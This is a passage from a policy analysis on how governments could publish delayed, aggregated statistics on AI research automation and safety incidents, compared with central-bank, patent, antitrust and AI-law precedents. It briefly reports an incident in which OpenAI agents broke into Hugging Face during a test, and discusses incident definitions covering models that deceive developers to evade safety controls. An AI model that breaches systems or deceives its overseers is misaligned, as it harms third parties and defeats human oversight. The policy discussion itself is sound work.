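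Totals come out much sooner. FRED's *Central Bank; Loans to Domestic Banks Through the Discount Window; Asset, Transactions*, a quarterly series for the whole system, covered the first quarter of 2026 by June 11, about ten weeks after the quarter ended. Readers can see quickly whether banks as a group are borrowing more, and find out later which banks were. AI data could be released the same way, with industry figures after a few months and company names after a few years, though with so few developers, even the early total would need to be made less precise.

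The two-year lag delayed public scrutiny of the 2023 banking crisis. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March of that year, the central bank lent heavily to other banks. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the names behind 3,525 discount-window loans from the first quarter of 2023 became public only in 2025. By then the names could no longer cause a run on a struggling bank, but they also came too late to influence the immediate response.

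Banks might still avoid borrowing if they expect to be identified later. HousingWire's *Federal Reserve warns discount window becoming too transparent* reports that central bank officials raised concerns about disclosure in 2011, the year a freedom-of-information request from Bloomberg and Fox News forced the release of documents on loans made during the financial crisis. A limited search found no study of how the two-year lag affects borrowing. The arrangement therefore shows that a law can set a lag and an agency can keep to it, but not that two years is the right length.

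### Meeting transcripts: five years for candour

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee releases the records of each meeting in stages. In 2004, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, it released a statement of its decision shortly after each meeting, the minutes about six weeks later, and the full transcript after five years. The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* explains that the long wait for transcripts helps members exchange views candidly.

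In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tested whether members speak differently when they know that a transcript will eventually be published. They used software to compare what members said before and after the committee became more open in 1993. In theory, publication could make members prepare better (discipline) or avoid unpopular views (conformity). The researchers found large changes in how members spoke and evidence of both effects. Their measure of members' influence on one another suggested that discipline was the stronger effect.

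LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) reports that members used more reasoned argument in the years of openness, but openness may not have been the cause. The shift began well before the first release and coincided almost exactly with Alan Greenspan's appointment as chair in August 1987.

Together, the studies give little reason to fear that delayed publication would ruin candid discussion, but members apparently still took publication into account when it was five years away. The transcripts name every speaker, so the effect should be weaker for an average that names no company. The effect would matter more for accounts of incidents, which readers could often trace to a company no matter how long the publisher waited.

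### Patent applications: 18 months for inventions

Patents provide the best evidence of how rivals use information they receive earlier. Until 2000, the US patent office normally kept an application secret until it granted the patent. Since November 29, 2000, the default has been publication after 18 months (Baruffaldi and Simeth, *Patents and knowledge diffusion*).

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) estimates that the change brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. It compares US patents with "twin" European patents that the new law did not affect, to separate the law's effect from other trends. After the change, later patents cited the US ones more often and sooner, a sign that knowledge was spreading faster. Highly similar patents overlapped less, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies wasted less effort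 on duplicate research. Patents in distant but related areas overlapped more.

In a working-paper version, Hegde and colleagues also found that research spending rose by 4%, rather than falling, at companies with one standard deviation more exposure to long delays in granting patents. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* measured duplication differently, by how often existing patents blocked later applications, and also found less of it in both the US and European systems.

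Earlier publication could also have costs. In *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (2018), the first group of economists reasoned that inventors might take smaller steps by building on recent disclosures, or free-ride on others' work, so the total amount of invention could in theory go up or down. They still consider their evidence a reason to oppose proposed limits on early publication, according to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*.

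Applied to AI, the same evidence can support either side. Faster follow-on research is a benefit of the patent system, but someone who wants to avoid speeding up AI development would see it as a drawback. Patent holders can also legally stop others from copying their inventions, while a developer would have no such protection for a research method published in an official report. If publishing technical details a year and a half earlier visibly changes what rivals do, delaying publication by a similar period could slow rivals down.

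An average capital share contains no technique to copy, so the patent studies have little bearing on it. They are more relevant to the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report. The company did so for fear of "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as co-founder Sam McCandlish put it in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Unlike a publication lag, the redactions have no stated end date. Anthropic could have agreed to release the removed passages after two years. By then, rivals might have found the methods themselves, and researchers could still have checked METR's reasoning.

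### Different lags for different measures

Following the central bank's practice, the publisher could set a different delay for each kind of information. It could release capital share after three months and the distribution of compute, which is more sensitive, after a year or more. It should release findings about the causes of incidents as soon as it can remove identifying details and dangerous specifics, because it is beneficial for these findings to spread quickly, even between competitors.

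Companies' own disclosures already have different lags. Mint reports that the figures Anthropic published on September 17 covered August for AI-led research and a week in mid-July for the division of compute. The compute figures were therefore about two months old, and the research figures only a few weeks old.

A publisher could also release more precise figures as the data ages. For the five developers with 100 units of compute in total, it could publish a range of 90 to 115 after three months and the exact total after two years. The exact total would still let B estimate A's compute, but only as it was two years earlier. This would preserve the detailed record for researchers while giving everyone else an approximate figure in time to use it.

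Different lags make the publisher's checks harder, though, because rivals could combine an early percentage with a later dollar amount.

### Waiting until a model is public

Another approach is to release information about a model's development once customers can use the model. Rivals can then test its capabilities themselves, so there is less left to protect. Developers already publish benchmark scores when they release a new model.

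The weakness is that the most informative data may concern models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR estimated 1.9, and Infobae attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The difference between the two estimates is modest, since 1.7 lies well within METR's confidence interval. The unreleased models mainly add evidence that the faster pace continued.

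If disclosure were required only after a model's public release, a developer could also postpone it by keeping the model internal. METR's report covered three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, and one from 2022. Data on the 2022 model would still be secret under such a rule. A time limit would solve this, for example by requiring publication when the model is released or after 12 months, whichever is earlier.

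Aggregation also makes it hard to tie publication to model releases, because five developers don't release their models on the same day. If the publisher waited for all five, the slowest would set the date. If it added the developer's data after each release, the change in the total would reveal that developer's figure. Measures such as capital share describe a company's research as a whole, so their publication couldn't be tied to any one model's release.

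### Early release when a figure crosses a threshold

A publisher could normally keep a long lag and shorten it when something important happens. For example, the law could require immediate publication if AI systems led more than half of AI research, on average across developers.

Existing rules tie some releases to an event. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), data on emergency lending programmes are released one year after the programme's authorization ends, rather than one year after each loan. For its 2023 emergency programme, the Federal Reserve released data on all 9,812 transactions when the programme formally ended in March 2025. But the end of a programme is public and easy to date. A limited search found no official statistics that are released early because a confidential figure has crossed a threshold.

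If such a trigger caused an unscheduled release, everyone, including rivals who might speed up in response, would know that the threshold had just been crossed, even before reading the figure. If everyone knew the rule, they could also infer from each month without a release that the average was still below 50%, so the trigger would partly undo the delay at all times.

The mean can also hide a company that is far ahead of the others. Suppose AI systems lead 30% of research at four developers and 90% at the fifth. The mean is 42%, which would not trigger the rule. A rule that applied to each company separately would catch this case, but readers would try to guess which company had triggered it, and might be able to work it out from recent product releases.

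People can also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. After METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood in the coming weeks. METR's overall estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so whether a trigger set at 2 had been met would have depended on which value the publisher accepted.

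A fixed calendar would reduce some of these problems. On a preset date each quarter, the publisher could state whether the average was above or below the threshold, and release the figure itself after the normal lag. Rivals would learn up to three months late that the threshold had been crossed, and nobody would have to interpret an unexpected announcement.

The lag could also change with experience. Federal Reserve History's *Transparency has become a core principle of modern central banking* describes how the Fed's interest-rate committee once disclosed its actions only in an annual report, then moved to a 90-day lag after the Freedom of Information Act of 1967. The committee cut the lag to 45 days in 1975 and 30 days in 1976. An AI publisher could likewise start with a longer lag and shorten it if the early releases did no visible harm, but given the pace of AI development in 2026, it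 would have to do so faster than the committee, which took nine years.

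## What do AI laws and reports already release in this form?

A California law already requires a state agency to turn confidential company reports into an annual release of anonymized, aggregated information about safety incidents. Neither that law nor the main federal bill that copies it requires a similar release on AI research automation.

### California's yearly incident report

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

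All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report need only include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

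The law exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't obtain them through a records request. The office or the state's attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. That permission doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read.

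From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing. The entry for this report in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026, before the first report was due. The register has a space for a link to each report, which suggests that the public will be able to read them.

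SB 53 sets no separate publication delay. Each report covers the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report, so an incident reviewed in December could appear within weeks, while one reviewed in January would not appear for almost a year. If a developer discovered an incident in late December 2026 and reported it in mid-January, the incident would first appear in the report due in January 2028.

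The law also sets no minimum number of incidents or companies that a published figure must cover. If the office had reviewed two incidents, both at the same developer, it would have to decide whether it could safely publish the number two. The reporting section defines neither "anonymized" nor "aggregated", so the office could release a count, a table of incidents by type, or short accounts without names, though readers might still trace those accounts to a company. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The format of the first report is one of those choices, and other governments could copy it.

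Every incident report has to say whether internal use was involved, so the office could publish the share of incidents that involved it. That statistic would come close to the subject of AI research, but internal use includes much more than research, and a share of incidents doesn't show how much work the models do. If a company gave its agents ten times as much research to do and had no incidents, it would still add nothing to the figure.

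### Incidents missing from the count

SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. The law's definition of an incident probably explains it. According to National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also count as incidents.

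The first yearly report could therefore leave out the year's best-known incident. If the office reported zero incidents, readers might conclude that nothing serious had happened, rather than that nothing had met the legal definition.

OpenAI has asked California to tighten the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such cases would enter the yearly figures only if the legislature also widened the definition of a reportable incident. The count would then rise even if the models' behavior had not changed.

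A federal bill responding to the same attack has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow or shut down a system. But the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to third parties, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

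California's count could also shrink if the federal government started its own scheme. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of a report to California, even if that standard doesn't send anything to the state. Suppose five developers have two incidents each, and two of them switch to the federal scheme. Unless the federal government passed on their reports, California's total would fall from ten to six without any improvement in safety. The office would need to state how many developers reported to it so that readers don't misunderstand the fall.

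### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would set up a similar system nationally. The table compares that version with California's law.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipient of company reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
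| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts without that condition |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the under secretary agrees to |
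| First yearly report due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Recipients of the yearly report | Legislature and governor | Congress and the president |
| Information left out | Anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws prohibit | Anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety or national security |

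The federal definition of an incident is broader and might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. Its exception for evaluations applies only to deception that a test was designed to elicit. If two developers interpreted "loss of control" differently, their reports shouldn't be counted together, so the under secretary would have to define the phrase before publishing a count.

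The exclusion for risk-prevention mechanisms could remove the most useful part of an incident account. Other developers would want to know which safeguard failed and why, but a developer could argue that this information would help someone defeat its remaining safeguards. The under secretary might avoid this by reporting only causes shared by several incidents.

Congress and the president would receive the yearly report, but the bill's reporting clause doesn't require anyone to publish it. A member of Congress could release it, or the Commerce Department could post it online. A law meant to inform the public would need to specify who publishes the report and by when.

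State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports too, including the internal-use summaries. This would let states act on information that California's law keeps within a smaller group, but it would also put sensitive documents in more offices, any of which could leak them. The bill allows but doesn't require the under secretary to write rules for sending the reports securely to those states.

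Other parts of the bill would make anonymization harder. The under secretary would publish a list of large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Readers would then know most of the companies that could have had an incident. Each large developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of a yearly audit under its own name. If a company's audit described a faulty monitoring system, and the government later described an incident that such a system had missed, readers would probably link the incident to that company.

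The bill's rule about redactions covers the audits but not the yearly incident report. When a company removes information from a document it has to publish, it must describe the kind of information and explain why it was removed. It must also keep that information for at least five years and send an unredacted copy to the under secretary. Neither this bill nor SB 53 requires the government to explain what it has left out of its yearly report, so readers of a short report may not be able to tell whether there were few incidents or officials withheld most of the information about them.

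The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the threshold for this group at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The organization would report to the government at least every six months, and its work would cover risks from internal use. It could help with any future statistics by comparing a company's answers with internal logs, a check that a total from only a few companies needs.

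The bill is unlikely to become law in its July form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the full text had not appeared by November 29. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan may be better placed to reintroduce a bill than Obernolte, a Republican.

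The revision would affect California's report. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting, and Trahan's office said it was aimed at laws including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The November summary would instead let stronger state laws survive. Two governments could then publish anonymized reports about many of the same incidents, with different definitions and dates. If the federal report counted five incidents and California's counted four of the same five, readers could ask why one incident met only the federal definition, and the answer might reveal which company was involved. To prevent this, the two offices would need to compare drafts before either published.

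### Bills that mention AI research

Only one of these bills, in the text released so far, would require developers to report AI research automation itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Moran drafted in June, would require a developer to tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a model showed, "when unprompted", that it could materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research. The developer would have to report this only if it also knew or reasonably believed that it could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The bill would apply only to models and developers that the department designates.

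The word "unprompted" makes this requirement narrow. A model that started improving AI systems without anyone asking would be reportable under Moran's bill. But in the research that Anthropic classifies as led by Claude, a person still gives the system a high-level prompt, so much of that work might not be reportable, however quickly its share grew. Reports under the bill could therefore leave out a gradual transfer of research from people to AI systems.

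The bill would also exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and it does not require a public total. The department would inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any supplemental report, which a developer would file as it learned more.

In return, it offers companies protection similar to what statistics agencies give. No federal, state or local government could use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, and the report could not be used as evidence in court. There are exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the duty to report. An agency could still act against the company using evidence it had obtained independently. This protection might make companies more willing to report events before they know whether they are serious. But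 the government could use the reports for more than statistics, and intelligence and law-enforcement agencies could receive them.

The releases in these texts cover incidents and not research automation, but this is a small sample. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words as SB 53 for its yearly report, so the two are closer to one example than two. One plausible reason for the focus on incidents is that a law can define an incident and require a report when one happens, whereas measuring automation requires companies to agree on what to count and to keep counting it.

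The internal-use summaries wouldn't fill that gap even if a government could aggregate them. They describe catastrophic risk, which a company could assess at length without saying what share of its research AI systems do. If there were five large developers, California would receive about 20 summaries a year, each in the company's own terms. To produce a statistic, the state would need to ask all five the same question. The legislature would also have to extend the yearly report, which now covers only incidents.

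The FRONTIER Act's thresholds depend on "AI-related development expenditures", which include spending on development, training, security and evaluation, so every company near a threshold would have to calculate this amount. If the under secretary asked for the amount and how much of it went on compute, the government could work out something close to capital share. This would require changing the bill's text, because the registration form covers only identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The definition would also need adjusting, because it counts spending over three years and includes affiliated companies.

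Trahan's revised bill may be an exception. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also set rules on disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to help build new models while people do little of the work. Without the bill's text, it is unclear whether companies would disclose the information to the public, to an auditor or only to the government. An audit of how a company controls self-improving systems would also not necessarily measure how much research those systems do.

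Laws elsewhere could contain clauses that these texts lack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day California's first report is due. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and issue yearly reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois has also passed a bill on frontier model safety. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the information they receive. Neither article provides for published industry totals, though other EU rules might.

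### Unnamed models in a UK report

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published anonymized results without a law requiring it to. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models without naming them. It found, for example, that models could complete about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

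The report also compared companies' safeguards without naming the models. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a way around the safeguards of one model as around those of another released six months earlier. The comparison shows that safeguards can improve quickly, and anonymity spares the developer of the weaker model bad headlines. But customers can't use the finding to choose between models, and journalists can't use it to learn which company should do better.

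The institute avoids incompatible company figures by running the tests itself. It can give every model the same tasks and score them the same way, so no developer can choose a flattering definition. This works for measuring capabilities, but only company records can show how much research is automated.

It is also easier to keep names hidden with more than 30 models than with five developers, though a few details can reveal them. If a chart shows each unnamed model's release date, anyone with a list of releases can identify the models. Even without dates, readers can often guess which model scored highest. Identification matters less for data on capabilities, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. It would matter more for data on a company's use of compute, which outsiders can't measure.

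### How METR settles what to publish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* names the four companies, but METR let each decide which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version.

This lets a company stop METR from publishing a fact, but not from publishing its opinion. For instance, a company could refuse to let METR publish how often its monitoring system had failed, but could not make METR call the system reliable. Readers may then have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. METR's later assessment of Anthropic had this problem, though METR described in general terms what the company had cut, which helped readers judge how far to trust the published reasoning.

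Under SB 53, a government agency, the Office of Emergency Services, decides what would compromise a trade secret, and companies have no formal right to approve the yearly report. This prevents a developer from removing an embarrassing incident, but officials may not recognize which technical details would help a competitor or identify a company. The office could borrow one step from METR and show each developer the passages about its own incidents before publication. The developer could object to a detail and explain why, but the office would make the final decision and state in the report what kind of information it had left out.

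METR's procedure was also much faster than a yearly report, taking nine weeks to publish, including company approval. With only four companies, an office could negotiate over individual passages and still publish several times a year. But METR's companies had volunteered. If a government report depended on voluntary approval, a company could withdraw just as its results became worrying, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory even if companies have a say in the wording.

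## What would publication cost the companies?

A published figure could harm a frontier developer in four ways: rivals could copy its strategy, rivals could learn how they compare with it, customers and investors could react badly, and foreign developers could benefit. Aggregation and delay reduce some of these harms much more than others.

### Four kinds of harm

Rivals would need detailed data to copy a developer's strategy. A breakdown of compute by purpose could show that a successful developer had moved most of its experiments to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a rival could do the same without paying for the experiments that led to that decision. Chan and colleagues see a milder version of this risk in records of researchers' time, which show what AI systems are successfully automating. Aggregation removes most of the danger. If one developer spends 60% of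 its experimental compute on reinforcement learning and four others spend 20%, the mean is 28%, which doesn't match any developer's strategy. If every developer has adopted the same strategy, the average does reveal it, but only newcomers learn anything from it. Delay also helps if developers change their plans often.

A company can still learn where it stands from aggregated data, and aggregation may even help it do so. A developer with a capital share of 50% can't tell from its own accounts whether that is unusual, but it could tell from a published mean of 68%. The public still wouldn't know which company was behind. The leaders would lose out, since a laggard that discovers the gap may spend more to close it. A long delay makes the comparison less useful, unless companies tend to keep the same order from year to year.

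Customers and investors are more likely to react to figures on safety and reliability, such as incidents or defects in AI-written code. Comparisons between people and AI systems could embarrass a company whatever the result. Chan and colleagues note that if people working with AI do much better than AI alone, this undermines the marketing of autonomous agents, and if AI alone does better, it may add to fears about unemployment. Leaving out names protects the company responsible, but after a report of serious sabotage, customers might doubt all five developers. The four innocent ones would then have a reason to publicly deny involvement, which would expose the fifth.

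A delay gives a company time to fix a fault before customers hear of it. But the loss of customers isn't always worth preventing, because a customer who leaves over a failed safeguard is making good use of the information.

Foreign developers that don't report to the scheme would get its figures without disclosing their own. They may care less about which American company is ahead than about how fast the leaders are improving and how those companies use their compute, so an industry total could be almost as useful to them as a single company's figure. Aggregation would therefore do little to protect the reporting companies from these competitors, and the publisher would have to rely on delay or less precise figures.

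### How much do rivals already know?

Publication does little harm if rivals already know what the figures would reveal. IFP thinks this is probably true of industry-level technical measures. Its examples include scaling laws (formulas that relate the resources put into a model to its capabilities), the contributions of data and algorithms to progress, and the best division of compute between kinds of training. IFP instead cites the public interest to justify publishing companies' own data on automation.

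The claim about industry-level measures is a judgment, and IFP gives no data for it. The companies' behaviour provides some indirect evidence. IFP recalls that OpenAI published the architecture, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. By 2024 many developers had stopped disclosing even pre-training compute, although Chan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. The companies would have gained little from withholding these details if rivals had already known them all.

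But the compute behind a particular model is a company-level figure, not an industry measure. The companies' retreat shows that they see a disadvantage in disclosing such figures, which IFP doesn't deny. It is much weaker evidence about whether competitors would learn anything new from an average.

But companies still publish some figures. Anthropic released its figure for AI-led research under its own name, so publishing a headline percentage apparently does it little harm, or even helps it. Chan and colleagues think companies might publish the results of sabotage drills, like benchmark scores, only when the results are good. The harm from disclosing a measure therefore depends partly on the result, and a company may publish a figure in a good year but call it sensitive in a bad one.

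This is a problem for IFP's remedy. IFP wants employees to press their leaders for more openness and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to help restore the old norms, but it does not recommend a legal duty to disclose these data. Under a voluntary scheme, companies would probably leave out the unflattering figures. Compulsory confidential reports would include them, and publishing only an aggregate would mean that no company had to release them under its own name.

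IFP's exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about could also be large. An industry-wide statistic can hint at a breakthrough without describing it. If the yearly gain in compute efficiency jumped from twofold to fivefold, a foreign developer would know to look for the cause. The same report predicts that research advances inside frontier companies will become more valuable to rivals and intelligence services as automation proceeds, and recommends that US agencies help guard them against espionage. If that prediction is right, the argument that rivals already know most of what matters may weaken just as the published data becomes more interesting.

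### Mandatory accounts and innovation in Europe

Companies in many industries oppose disclosure rules because, they say, competitors will take advantage. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company fears this or is using it as an excuse. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, tested the claim on financial statements, which European Union rules require limited-liability companies to publish. Full statements include a management report on risks, research and strategy. Countries may let smaller private companies file less, typically only a short balance sheet with brief notes.

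Each country sets its own size limits for the exemption, so the same industry can face a stricter rule in one country than in another. The economists built a single Europe-wide distribution of company sizes for each industry and calculated what share of those companies would have to report under each country's limits. This kept national differences in company size, which might have other causes, from distorting the comparison. They then compared innovation across up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

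Where the rules covered an additional 10% of an industry's companies, the share of companies that innovated was 5% lower than average (for example, 38% instead of 40%). The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall because a few companies, mostly larger ones, spent more. Companies that had to report innovated less, while others, such as their competitors, suppliers and customers, innovated more. Reporting was also associated with lower profit margins and lower sales from products new to the market, which is consistent with rivals using what they learned.

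A second test used Germany, which barely enforced its reporting rule until a reform in 2007. Breuer and colleagues compared local markets with many limited-liability companies to markets with few, in a sample of more than 20,000 companies from 2002 to 2013. Total innovation spending did fall in this test. The decline came mainly from niche markets with only one or two companies, most of them small.

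These results support the companies' complaint about named disclosure, but they apply only partly to aggregated AI data, because an industry average doesn't reveal one company's profits as its accounts do. The largest European companies always had to report, so the study can't show what happens when a very large company first has to do so. It does suggest that a smaller developer with an unusual approach has more to lose than a company whose spending outsiders already try to estimate. The study also relied on an arrangement like the proposed one, in which companies reported their innovation confidentially to national statistical offices or research centres. The economists preferred this source partly because companies had less reason to adjust their answers for the public.

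### Concrete prices in Denmark

Publication sometimes benefits companies at their customers' expense. Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to post list prices but give confidential discounts that averaged about a quarter of the list price or more. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to publish what each producer actually charged. It hoped builders would use the figures to find bargains and so push prices down.

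*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average concrete prices rose by 15 to 20% in less than a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2%. The published data covered two grades of concrete at 18 production sites in three regions. For each site, the authority gave the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months late. Near the city of Aarhus, prices at four plants at first varied by up to 30% around their mean, but by the end they varied by only 2 to 4% and the largest discounts had disappeared.

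A secret discount wins orders only until rivals match it. Once producers could see one another's real prices, they could respond quickly to any discount, so they had less reason to offer one. The timing fits this explanation, since the authority released January's prices on April 8, 1994, and prices around Aarhus rose by 20 to 25% between April and July.

Albaek and colleagues considered other causes and found them weak. Construction was recovering, but even in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. The price of cement, the main raw material, fell. But the economists had no prices from before 1994 or from regions without publication, so they could not make the comparisons that would have settled the question. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996.

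The Danish figures identified each producer, which matters because it lets rivals retaliate against a price cut. Suppose four plants charge 400 kroner for a cubic metre and one secretly drops to 320. If prices are published by plant, the others can see which plant cut its price and go after its customers in return. If only the average is published, they see it fall from 400 to 380 and know that someone cut prices, but not who. With only two plants, each could work out the other's price from the average and its own. An aggregate from five AI developers would partly conceal each company's figures, but less so from anyone with outside knowledge.

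What the figure measures also matters. Capital share is not a price, and it's hard to see how developers could use it to charge customers more. Salary data is more likely to cause problems. Chan and colleagues suggest salaries as one way to measure researchers' performance, and developers could use an official average to see whether they were paying more than they needed to. Researchers would then bear the cost. Danish prices rose despite a three-month lag, so the same lag might not protect salaries either.

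### The former US safety zone

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US antitrust law, worry about the same effect when companies share data among themselves. Competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information even if they never explicitly agree on prices. The agencies' 1996 policy statements on health care described a "safety zone" of conditions under which they would not normally challenge an exchange. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) reports that the FTC applied the conditions to other industries in 2014 and the Justice Department cited them in guidance for human resources staff.

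The table applies these conditions to the invented figures from earlier: five developers with 50, 35, 6, 5 and 4 units of compute, and five capital shares with a mean of 68%.

| Condition | Total research compute | Mean capital share |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Met if an independent body collects the data | Met if an independent body collects the data |
| Data are more than three months old | Depends on the lag | Depends on the lag |
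| At least five contributors | Met, with none to spare | Met, with none to spare |
| No contributor makes up more than 25% of the statistic | Failed, at 50% and 35% | Met, since each counts for 20% |
| Readers can't identify a contributor's data | Failed, since the runner-up can estimate the leader's compute | Doubtful if several companies publish their own shares |

With five companies, the average share is 20%, and the largest company's share could be no more than 25%. Compute at frontier developers is unlikely to be that evenly spread. A pooled capital share, which weights each company by its research budget, would probably fail for the same reason. Even the simple mean would fail if one of the five developers dropped out, and METR's risk report covered only four companies. An exchange outside the antitrust safety zone wasn't automatically illegal, but the companies had no assurance that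 the agencies wouldn't challenge it.

### What has replaced the safety zone

The Justice Department withdrew the policy statements on February 3, 2023, and the FTC followed on July 14, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Doha Mekki, a Justice Department official, had explained the reasons in a speech the day before her department acted, which McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarizes. She said that exchanges managed by a third party can do as much damage as direct ones, and that new algorithms and AI can make data more than three months old more valuable to competitors. Frontier developers would be among the companies best equipped to extract information from old statistics.

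No general rule has replaced the zone. The agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they invited comments on new guidance until April 24, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

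For now, the best indication of what information sharing the Justice Department will accept is its proposed settlement in May 2026 with Agri Stats, a data company. The company collected prices, output and costs from meat processors and gave them detailed reports on one another. The government alleged that this let processors raise prices to restaurants and grocery stores, which had no access to the reports (Associated Press, *Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case*, 2026). Katerberg (2026), in *Crying Fowl*, calls the terms the department's most detailed account so far of the line between acceptable benchmarking and unlawful sharing.

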